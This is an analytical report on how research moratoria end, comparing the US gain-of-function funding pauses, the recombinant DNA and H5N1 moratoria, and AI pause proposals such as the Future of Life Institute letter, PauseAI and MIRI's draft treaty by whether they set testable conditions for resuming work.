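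Planned work on trading systems is different, because the exchange knows in advance what has to change. As of July 2026, Nasdaq intended to move later that year to trading 23 hours a day, with a one-hour break. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes how Nasdaq would handle share splits, mergers and symbol changes under that timetable. Nasdaq would halt the affected share before 9 p.m. and reopen it by auction at 8 a.m., giving firms the night to update their records. A fixed reopening time is reasonable for routine work that firms have done many times, but nobody could have set one in advance for the 2013 failure.

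## The 2014–2017 pause on gain-of-function funding

The US government paused funding for some virus experiments for 38 months, from 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017. It used that time to develop a policy for judging proposals one at a time, not to show that the experiments were safe.

### What stopped and what carried on

Three laboratory accidents earlier in 2014 prompted the pause. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead to another laboratory. Researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government cold room. A government laboratory contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with H5N1, a strain that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it.

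Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that none of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous. But they happened in laboratories that should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country, and a similar mistake with a deliberately strengthened virus could start a pandemic. Two of the diseases involved, SARS and MERS, kill about 10% and 35% of patients respectively, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of how the health department oversees this research.

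During the pause, federal agencies told laboratories working under contract to stop, but stopping was voluntary for scientists using existing grants or private money. Computer modelling, work on isolated genes and the tracking of natural flu strains continued, as long as nobody expected them to produce a strengthened live virus.

In November 2014 the U.S. Government reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had found 18 projects that the pause might cover. NIH wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to work out whether the pause applied to their experiments. The count later rose to 21. Ten of those projects, all on influenza or MERS, received exceptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which cites a New York Times interview with Francis Collins, then NIH's director.

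The head of the funding agency had to confirm in writing that each exception was urgently necessary. Epstein stresses "urgently", since necessary work that could wait for the new policy did not qualify. Ten exceptions out of 21 is a lot for such a strict test, so either the pause covered much urgent work or officials interpreted "urgently" loosely.

### A policy, not a safety finding

The October 2014 text made the end of the pause depend on "a robust and broad deliberative process" and a new policy, but set no date and no minimum standard for the policy. The condition could have been met by a policy that allowed nearly every experiment or almost none.

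In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for curbs on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer methods. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do the work safely, and that the risks and benefits were hard to weigh accurately because results are often unexpected. The government did commission an assessment, but funding could resume regardless of its findings.

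There is good reason not to require a finding that a whole field is safe, because the danger of an experiment depends on the virus, the change the scientists expect to make, the building and the staff. A single verdict would either let careless laboratories restart along with careful ones or keep both shut, whereas a policy can distinguish between them.

The drawback is that the government could meet the condition just by finishing its own paperwork. It did not have to show that it had corrected the failures behind the three accidents. It handled those failures through separate safety reviews and a "stand-down", during which government laboratories checked their procedures. The virus pause began because of mishandled samples but ended with a rule about which experiments to fund. At Salem, by contrast, the NRC kept the plant shut until the company had dealt with the breakers that failed.

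### Nineteen months of advice and nineteen of drafting

The U.S. Government planned to spend six months on advice and three on writing the policy. Each stage took about 19 months.

| Date | Step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | First National Academies symposium | Discussion of the scientific questions behind the risks and benefits |
| 5 May 2015 | Advisory board approves a design for the risk-benefit study | Instructions for the contractor |
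| January 2016 | Contractor presents the study | Evidence for the board's first draft of its advice |
| March 2016 | Second National Academies symposium | Comments on the draft |
| 24 May 2016 | Advisory board finalises its advice | Recommendations to the government |
| 9 January 2017 | White House issues guidance | A model for each department's review process |
| 19 December 2017 | Health department adopts its framework | A working review process and the end of the pause for its research |

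The advisory board was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. Its tasks were to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits and to recommend how the government should judge proposals. Within weeks of the pause, the board was discussing a draft statement of its questions and concerns about the pause, according to its minutes (NSABB 2014). It approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) more than six months after the pause began. The government had expected the board's final recommendations by then, but the main study was still being designed.

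NIH commissioned that study from Gryphon Scientific, a private company. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes eight months of work in three parts. The first produced numerical estimates of the risk of accidents. The second assessed security risks such as theft and misuse, partly in numbers, and the third assessed the benefits. The full report was about 1,000 pages long.

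The study measured how much riskier it was to work with a modified virus than with its natural form. That comparison helps in deciding which experiments need more scrutiny, but it does not show whether any of them is safe enough, which also depends on how risky the natural virus is. Suppose a modified virus is ten times as likely as the natural one to start a pandemic after a laboratory accident. If the chance for the natural virus is one in a billion, the chance for the modified virus is one in 100 million. But if the chance for the natural virus is one in 10,000, the chance for the modified virus is one in 1,000, which few people would accept.

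NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis. According to the magazine Discover, it concluded that a few projects might be clearly necessary or clearly too dangerous, but most would fall in between and be hard to decide on. This conclusion supported judging projects individually.

The consultation included eight public meetings, about 100 invited speakers and comments from about 50 members of the public, according to Wolinetz (2020) in *Dual Use and Gain-of-Function Research Oversight Policy*, an NIH presentation. The board presented a draft of its advice at its own January meeting and to the National Academies in March, then revised it into NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

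After weighing the study and the other evidence, the board found that the research had potential public health benefits but also significant potential risks. Only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments seemed risky enough to need an extra review before funding. The board defined that subset as experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, meaning likely to cause serious illness or death. Earlier rules had named particular viruses, so they could leave out an equally dangerous experiment on an unlisted one.

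The definition applied to results that scientists could "reasonably anticipate". Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance, or there would be no reason to do it. Epstein replies that reviewers have to rely on a forecast, because if they waited for the result, the dangerous virus would already exist.

The board also wanted the government to consider overseeing privately funded work, and to use an advisory body open to the public when it reviewed its policies. The White House could not order oversight of privately funded work, because a policy on federal grants cannot bind people spending private money. Extending the policy to them would take new regulations or a new law.

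### Guidance that did not end the pause

On 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance on the kind of review departments needed before they could fund this research again. The office could not legally impose one policy on the whole government, so each department had to adopt its own. The pause would end for each department when it adopted its policy.

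The guidance followed the board's advice closely, with two important changes. The board had said that disease surveillance and vaccine production would usually not need the extra review unless they produced a dangerous enough virus, but the White House exempted both outright. The board had also wanted scientific evidence that the virus could arise naturally. The guidance replaced this test with whether the virus was a credible source of a future human pandemic, partly because such a pandemic might not have a natural origin.

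The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH and pays for most of this research, took another 11 months to adopt its framework, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). HHS announced that adopting the framework lifted the pause on the department's own research.

No other department adopted a policy equivalent to the health department's, so the 2014 pause remained in force for all of them, even though headlines in December 2017 reported that it was over. Epstein does not suggest that other departments were waiting to fund such work, but the health department's policy would not have allowed them to start.

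### From a general stop to separate reviews

Since December 2017 a proposal within the framework's scope has gone through these stages:

1. Scientists outside the project judge its merit. NIH tells its reviewers to note any experiment that may need the extra review, but not to let this affect the score.
2. The funding agency decides whether the research is reasonably likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it must refer the proposal to the health department.
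3. A departmental group reviews the risks, the benefits and the plan for managing the risks.
4. The group recommends whether to fund the project and on what conditions, and the funding agency makes the decision.

The group includes experts in science, laboratory safety, security, law, ethics and public health. HHS lists eight criteria for its review:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
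2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
5. The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents.
6. The scientists will communicate their results responsibly.
7. The funding arrangement allows the government to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
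8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Epstein considers the second criterion the most important. If a virus would probably never cause an outbreak on its own, creating it adds a danger while teaching scientists little about the diseases people are likely to face. The fifth criterion comes closest to addressing the accidents of 2014, because reviewers have to consider a laboratory's past conduct as well as its plans. Health officials told GAO that they examine an institution's history of following safety and security rules.

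Several of these tests already existed. In February 2013, shortly after influenza researchers ended their own voluntary moratorium, the health department began reviewing certain H5N1 experiments individually. It required, among other things, that the virus could evolve naturally, that no safer method would answer the question and that laboratories could manage the risks. It later extended the reviews to H7N9, another bird flu. The 2017 framework applied the same approach to any pathogen and made the balance of risks and benefits an explicit criterion.

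The health department's wording was looser than the White House's. The White House guidance called for a review to establish that a project satisfied every principle. Under the health department's framework, the review group "considers" the eight criteria along with other relevant factors, which could let a strong score on one make up for a weak score on another. Epstein does not know whether this affected any decision. He also reads the White House guidance as barring funding for any project the reviewers turned down, whereas GAO describes the group's recommendations as non-binding.

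The framework ended the default halt on funding for only some of the research. A proposal within its scope still could not be funded until someone had reviewed it. Research outside its scope, including some that the pause had stopped, could resume through the normal grant process. For example, the pause would have covered an experiment likely to make a mild flu virus slightly more harmful, but that experiment would not have needed the new review.

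### Four projects in seven years

For several years the Department of Health and Human Services listed three projects that had gone through the review. It now lists four, the last of which was referred in 2024.

| Year referred | Caught by the 2014 pause? | Review group's conclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Yes | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2019 | No | High-risk part not acceptable as proposed | Funded without that part |
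| 2024 | No | High-risk part not acceptable as proposed | Not funded |

Both projects that restarted concerned bird flu and had won their grants after peer review in 2013. When the pause began, the scientists had to redirect the money to other work, so the paused experiments waited more than four years for funding. The review group asked for changes that would raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIH wrote those changes into the terms of the grants. Funding for one of the projects ended in August 2020, less than two years after the government released it.

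The department has given two accounts of the third project. On an earlier page, it said the group had found some of the high-risk work acceptable with extra safeguards, but the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, chose to fund safer methods instead. GAO gave a similar account in 2023. According to the department's current page, the group found the high-risk work "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". Both accounts could be true if the work was acceptable only with the extra safeguards, but they differ on whether NIAID or the review group deserves credit for the cautious decision.

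Two of the 21 paused projects went through the new review and ten received exceptions, so at least nine had neither. Some of these may have ended or changed direction during the pause, and others may have fallen outside the new definition. When the pause ended, Discover noted that some of the research was already out of date.

Epstein reports that people who helped write the policy were surprised to see only four reviews in seven years. He contrasts that figure with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, which asked laboratory safety staff whether their institutions did research that might produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, but the answers suggest that dozens of institutions do such work. Either the staff misunderstood the definition or the review misses most of the research it should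 cover.

### What supporters and critics made of it

On the day the pause ended, Collins predicted that the new review would help scientists do the research safely and responsibly. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called the requirement for a department-level review excellent. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, was pleased that NIH-funded scientists finally had some clarity after years of stalled experiments and having to justify their work. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported these reactions.

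Inglesby also wanted to see the framework working before the pause ended. The government could have reviewed a few proposals, published what it learned and then lifted the pause. This would have been slow, since the first two projects did not receive funding until 2019. But the government could have immediately released the research outside the new definition and kept the pause only for the riskiest experiments. Those experiments had to wait for their reviews anyway, so Inglesby's plan would mainly have added a public test of how well the reviews worked.

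Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the framework "a small step forward" but doubted that the fourth criterion would exclude much. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between mammals, only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so no safer method will count as equally good. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, makes the related objection that a different experiment can serve the same purpose even if it answers a different question. Work on better vaccines, for example, might do as much to prepare for a bird-flu pandemic.

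The record partly supports Lipsitch and Evans. The review group found no feasible alternative to either of the 2018 projects that was safer and equally effective. In the third case, NIAID found other approaches worth funding once it set the high-risk experiments aside. Differences between the three projects may have justified these different findings. Still, the criterion would be harder to satisfy if scientists had to compare their experiment with other ways of achieving the same public health goal.

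Inglesby thought the surveillance exemption was a potentially serious weakness. A new virus is equally dangerous whether a scientist made it to improve surveillance or for any other reason. Under the exemption, whether anyone checked a project's risks depended on its stated purpose.

### The agency that pays also refers

The review group can examine only the projects that a funding agency sends it, so an agency that wants to support a project is also the first to judge whether it needs more scrutiny.

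The best-known dispute about this judgement concerned a grant for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the grant and later that the framework did not cover its renewal. But it required the scientists to stop and report to NIH if any modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research at Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID, denied it. Epstein attributes the quarrel to two meanings of the term, with Paul referring to any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci to work that required the special review.

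NIH maintains that the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. Epstein finds no definitive evidence about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or through contact with animals. He thinks NIH acted within its rights in its decision on the grant, given how much judgement the definition requires, but the decision did not need the agreement of anyone outside NIH.

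GAO found the definition too vague. Under the framework, agencies refer research they "reasonably anticipate" will involve an enhanced pathogen, but one expert told GAO that the phrase could mean either "more likely than not" or "certain". Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the wording was adequate, although NIAID had written its own guidance to help staff apply it. The guidance advised staff to refer doubtful cases, and a NIAID committee checked their decisions.

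The auditors also criticised the secrecy of the reviews. The department did not publish the qualifications of the group's members or explain how the group applied the criteria. Officials answered that staff had received threats over their supposed links to gain-of-function research, and that proposals contained confidential ideas. Those are good reasons to withhold names and experimental details, but the department could have published the members' areas of expertise and a short account of how it judged each criterion.

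GAO did not list a lack of independence among the framework's failings. The group is separate from the institute that wants to fund the research, and the two negative findings on the department's current page suggest that it does not approve everything. But its members are officials of the same department, and the funding agency makes the final decision. An outside scientist who disagreed would have no vote and, because the reasoning is private, little basis for a challenge.

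GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the reviews. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still listed both recommendations as open in March 2025. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that another GAO review found the department did not routinely tell the public about the risks of such projects or the measures taken to reduce them.

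### Rewriting the criteria

In 2022, the government asked the advisory board to re-examine the framework. COVID-19 had by then shown that a virus that spreads easily can do great damage even if it kills only a small share of the people it infects. In a draft report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board warned that the emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead reviewers to overlook some research. In its final report of March 2023, the board recommended extending the framework to moderate levels of transmissibility and virulence and ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

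In May 2024 the White House issued a government-wide policy under authority Congress granted it in December 2022. The policy ended both exemptions and covered viruses likely to cause moderate disease. It also defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". That is a much lower bar than more likely than not, so agencies will probably refer more proposals.

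The new policy also changed the rule on exceptions. In 2014 an agency head could exempt a project for as long as the pause lasted. Under the 2024 policy, a waiver requires a declared emergency and expires after 180 days, though the agency can renew it. Epstein would allow only one waiver per project, since 180 days should be long enough to finish a proper review.

He was surprised, however, that the White House had dropped the criterion that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Reviewers must still find that the benefits justify the risks, but a scientist could now defend making a virus that is very unlikely to arise in nature on the grounds that the knowledge might one day be useful. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* records that an executive order that year led NIH to pause some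 of this research again.

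## How other research moratoria ended

Biologists had twice stopped risky work voluntarily before the US government paused virus funding in 2014. They did so in 1974 with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and in 2012 with bird flu. In May 2025 the government again suspended funding for dangerous pathogen research. Each time, the work stopped before anyone had written the rules for resuming it.

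### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one species to DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They usually worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut that can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Some scientists feared that a harmful gene could escape from a laboratory and spread this way.

On 26 July 1974, eleven scientists, several of whom were using recombinant DNA techniques themselves, published the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself.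 The group asked only that scientists think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

Under the letter's terms, the moratorium would end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways of stopping the molecules from spreading. A laboratory could therefore satisfy the second condition without knowing whether its molecules were dangerous. Under the looser wording of the closing paragraph, scientists needed only to make "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and reach "some resolution" of the open questions.

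The group did not choose anyone to judge whether scientists had met these conditions, and it set no expiry date. It proposed an international meeting "early in the coming year". It also asked the NIH director to consider appointing a committee to oversee tests of the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules and write guidelines for laboratories.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on a potential rather than a demonstrated risk, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

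### Sorting experiments by risk

About 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should resume with suitable safeguards (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

Participants had made little progress on the first of the letter's conditions. They knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside, and even less about whether the added DNA would help the bacteria survive. The second condition looked more achievable, because participants realised that geneticists could build bacteria that barely multiplied outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

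The conference proposed four levels of containment. Minimal containment meant ordinary precautions such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Low containment added restricted access and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate containment required gloves, air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms, and weakened bacteria for most work. High containment required airlocks, showers and treatment of the air and waste leaving the laboratory. Participants then matched types of experiment to these levels.

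| Source of the DNA | Usual containment | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal | Stricter if the experiment poses a particular hazard |
| Bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | At least low | Moderate or high if the DNA could make the bacteria more harmful |
| Cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | Low | The safest bacteria available |
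| Warm-blooded animals | Moderate | Bacteria shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| Animal viruses | Moderate | The same, except for some purified and well-understood pieces |
| Highly dangerous pathogens, or any DNA with toxin genes | None adequate | Deferred |

This let the work return in stages. A scientist with a purified, well-understood piece of a virus that does not cause cancer could resume in a moderate-risk laboratory with existing bacteria. Copying the whole virus had to wait for weakened bacteria, which geneticists were still developing. Work with toxin genes had to wait for better containment, as did any experiment using more than 10 litres of culture to make a potentially harmful product.

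An experiment could also move to a lower containment level. Mammal DNA needed moderate containment partly because it might carry a hidden virus, but once scientists had fully characterised a fragment, they could follow the looser rules for purified virus DNA. Researchers could meet these conditions through their own work, by studying the DNA or building safer bacteria, whereas the scientists affected by the 2014 pause could not.

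The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium but made the rules stricter for some experiments. The 1974 letter that called for the moratorium had not asked scientists to stop putting mammal DNA into bacteria. After Asilomar, they were supposed to wait until they had weakened strains of bacteria to use.

The rankings were partly guesswork. Berg and colleagues expected estimates of the risks to be "difficult and intuitive at first", and acknowledged that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in nature. Many of the people judging the risks also wanted to do the experiments. The conference partly allowed for this by setting stricter standards at the start, to be relaxed or tightened as evidence came in, but did not give outsiders a veto.

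The conference could not force anyone to comply. It asked scientists to follow its proposals until their own countries had adopted rules. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded, which combined levels of physical and biological containment and continued to prohibit some experiments. The guidelines have lasted half a century, with many revisions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes some requirements for low-risk research.

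### Sixty days that lasted a year

The bird-flu moratorium followed two studies in which scientists made H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in the Netherlands led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals Nature and Science to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

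On 20 January 2012 both teams and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to give governments and organisations time to discuss "opportunities and challenges", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. During the pause they would not make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live H5N1 viruses already known to spread between ferrets. Lab Manager reported that the researchers also accepted the need to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures, and proposed an international forum.

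None of this set a test that a laboratory could pass. The pause was due to expire around 20 March whether or not the discussions had settled anything. The researchers extended it to allow time for reviews of laboratory safety and security, and it then continued until they chose to end it.

By October 2012, three of the leading researchers wanted to resume. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that some countries had met the safety and security conditions and others were close. They considered the work essential for preparing for a pandemic and thought anyone with approval from their government and institution should restart.

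The reviews had not produced a common standard. A Dutch advisory commission told its government that the enhanced level 3 containment in Erasmus MC's original permit was still suitable. Canada's public health agency had concluded in January 2012 that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed level 4, the highest. Fouchier and colleagues cited both decisions as evidence of careful review, but a laboratory acceptable under the Dutch advice might not have been allowed to do similar work in Canada.

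The researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, gave almost the same reason the researchers had given in October: the moratorium's aims had "been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. Work therefore resumed country by country. It stayed suspended in the United States and in US-funded laboratories abroad because the US government had not finished its funding rules. The health department adopted the rules the following month.

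The researchers themselves judged that they had met their aims. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had led the experiments that caused the dispute, stood to gain from a restart. This conflict of interest matters more for the original aim of public discussion than for the safety reviews, since national authorities made the safety decisions and others could check them. Nobody outside the group had to agree that the researchers had explained the benefits well enough, or that the discussion had changed anything.

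### An order with a 120-day deadline

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, covered far more than the three groups of viruses in the 2014 pause. It applied to work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, resist drugs or infect new species.

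The order ended funding outright for foreign institutions in "countries of concern" such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies had to suspend the rest "at least until the completion" of a new policy. The White House science office had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce it.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice to scientists issued that June, set a later end point, suspending funding at least until "implementation" of the policy. The order let agency heads make exceptions if they reported them to the White House, but NIH refused to consider requests, though it had granted exceptions during the 2014 pause.

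In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) found that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the choice of projects. Many involved bacteria or fungi that seemed to pose little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of the research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report dangerous projects, which, if true, means the suspension missed the experiments that most needed a restart criterion.

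The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH until August 2025, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he saw, people disagreed mainly about how much to make public and whether officials could grant waivers on national security grounds. Ebright thought an adequate policy could have been short. Both men wanted tighter restrictions, so they may have underestimated how hard it was to write rules that other scientists could follow.

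### What the 2026 policy allows back

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* appeared on 20 July 2026, 321 days late, but it did not end the funding suspension, which continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up a new review body. The original order had suspended funding "at least" until the policy was complete, which allowed the suspension to last longer.

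The deadline for the review body was 18 October 2026, and agencies had until 17 November to send guidance to research institutions. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue their own guidance, so that deadline would be 16 January 2027. The suspension does not end automatically on any of these dates. In its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift the suspension as soon as the guidance and the review body were in place.

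In early September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the research as paused. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy but mentioned neither agency guidance nor an end to the suspension. This is weak evidence that the suspension was still in force, because a brief legal summary could easily omit a recent notice.

Some of the suspended research will not return with federal money. The policy prohibits funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. "Potential" dangerous research, which could possibly lead to such an outcome, may receive funding after a review:

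1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the proposal falls within either definition.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits. Before the outside review, they must also plan changes to the experiment that would keep it from becoming dangerous research.
3. The new government-wide body reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
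4. The funding agency makes the decision.

An unreviewed proposal stays unfunded even after the 90-day target passes. If an approved project later appears to meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Unlike the health department's earlier review group, which saw only the projects that funding agencies referred, the new body may audit up to 25% of the declarations in which scientists report no such research. It must also name its members and publish an annual report. But the funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials, so its independence will depend on whom the agencies appoint.

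Scientists' reactions were mixed. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that vague wording would make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates work the government will never fund from work it may fund after review. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that shutting down broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

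### How long the stops were supposed to last

A moratorium's announced length is a poor guide to how long it will last when its end depends on an unfinished policy. The bird-flu pause and both federal suspensions lasted much longer than announced.

| Stop | Original timetable | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | International meeting early in 1975 | Meeting in February 1975, NIH guidelines in June 1976 |
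| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | About a year, and longer for US-funded work |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Under a year | 38 months |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025 | New policy in 120 days | Policy after 441 days, with the suspension still in force |

The bird-flu pause lasted about six times as long as planned. The policy required by the 2025 order took more than three and a half times as long as the order allowed, and agencies still had to put it into practice. These figures vary too much to give a reliable multiplier, but they suggest treating the announced length as a minimum.

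When the people writing a policy miss their deadline, the suspended scientists bear most of the immediate harm. An automatic expiry date for the moratorium would put more pressure on the writers, but it may be extended. The bird-flu researchers set an expiry date for theirs, then extended it when the reviews were not ready.

These four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not independent. Three concern dangerous pathogens and involve many of the same US agencies and scientists. The delays may have come as much from the long dispute over this research as from the work of writing a policy. Few other cases are available for comparison. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and counted only one earlier case in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium.

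That moratorium comes closest to a counterexample. The scientists planned a meeting for early 1975, held it on time and agreed there to restart most of the work. They could keep to the date because they controlled the meeting, whereas a new government policy needed the agreement of many officials. They also accepted provisional rules instead of waiting for NIH's guidelines, which took another 16 months.

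NIH could have done something similar in 2025 and 2026 for the bacterial and fungal projects on its list. If a quick review had confirmed that they posed little risk, the agency could have let them resume under provisional safeguards and kept the more dangerous experiments suspended. Instead, all the research it had identified as potentially dangerous was still waiting for the same guidance in July 2026.

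## What AI pause proposals say about ending a pause

Most of the best-known proposals to pause AI development set a goal for ending the pause, such as scientific agreement that the work is safe, but none includes a yes-or-no test that could be applied to a particular model.

A pause proposal can set no condition for resuming work, as some do, or it can set a goal or a test. A goal describes how things should stand before work resumes, but not how anyone would find out whether they do. A test also specifies what to measure and who judges the result. For example, the NRC applied a test when it required Salem's breakers to open with 31 ounces of force or less.

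The seven texts compared below are prominent but do not cover the whole field, so a lesser-known proposal may contain the test they lack.

### Goals without a judge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

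The letter called on laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which were meant to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But it did not make the end of the pause depend on the protocols. A laboratory could have resumed training after six months, the only firm number in the letter, with no protocols in place.

The campaign group PauseAI rejects a fixed length for the pause. Its page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says the pause should end only when there is a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. The page also says development should resume when it becomes possible to build "provably safe AI".

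Either condition could be met without the other. Most experts might agree, without any proof, that a model was safe enough. Or a mathematician might prove that a model could never do certain things, while others disagreed about whether those were the ones that mattered. The page does not specify which condition would take priority, or who would decide that either had been met.

PauseAI is much more exact about which models to pause than about what would end the pause. The pause would cover large, general models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or seem likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. A company could quickly check its model against the first two limits, but it has no comparable figure to meet for the pause to end.

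The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

A survey could measure both kinds of support, but someone would first have to decide which scientists to ask and how many had to agree. If the threshold were 60%, the ban's supporters could object that a large minority of experts still expected disaster, while a threshold of 95% would let a small group keep the ban in place indefinitely. The requirement for public support is as open-ended as the local consent that Japanese utilities wait for before restarting reactors, although in Japan everyone knows that the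 governor decides.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, drafted an international agreement in 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training until development could proceed without risking catastrophe. People could keep using existing AI applications that were safe.

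MIRI's draft treaty limits the amount of computing used for training, which inspectors could verify by tracking AI chips. The member states would not trust each other, so they would need limits they could check. They would also need a test that is just as easy to check for when one of them wanted to resume. As with most treaties, the members would presumably decide together when to relax the limits, and a government that suspected its rival of wanting a head start would have good reason to refuse.

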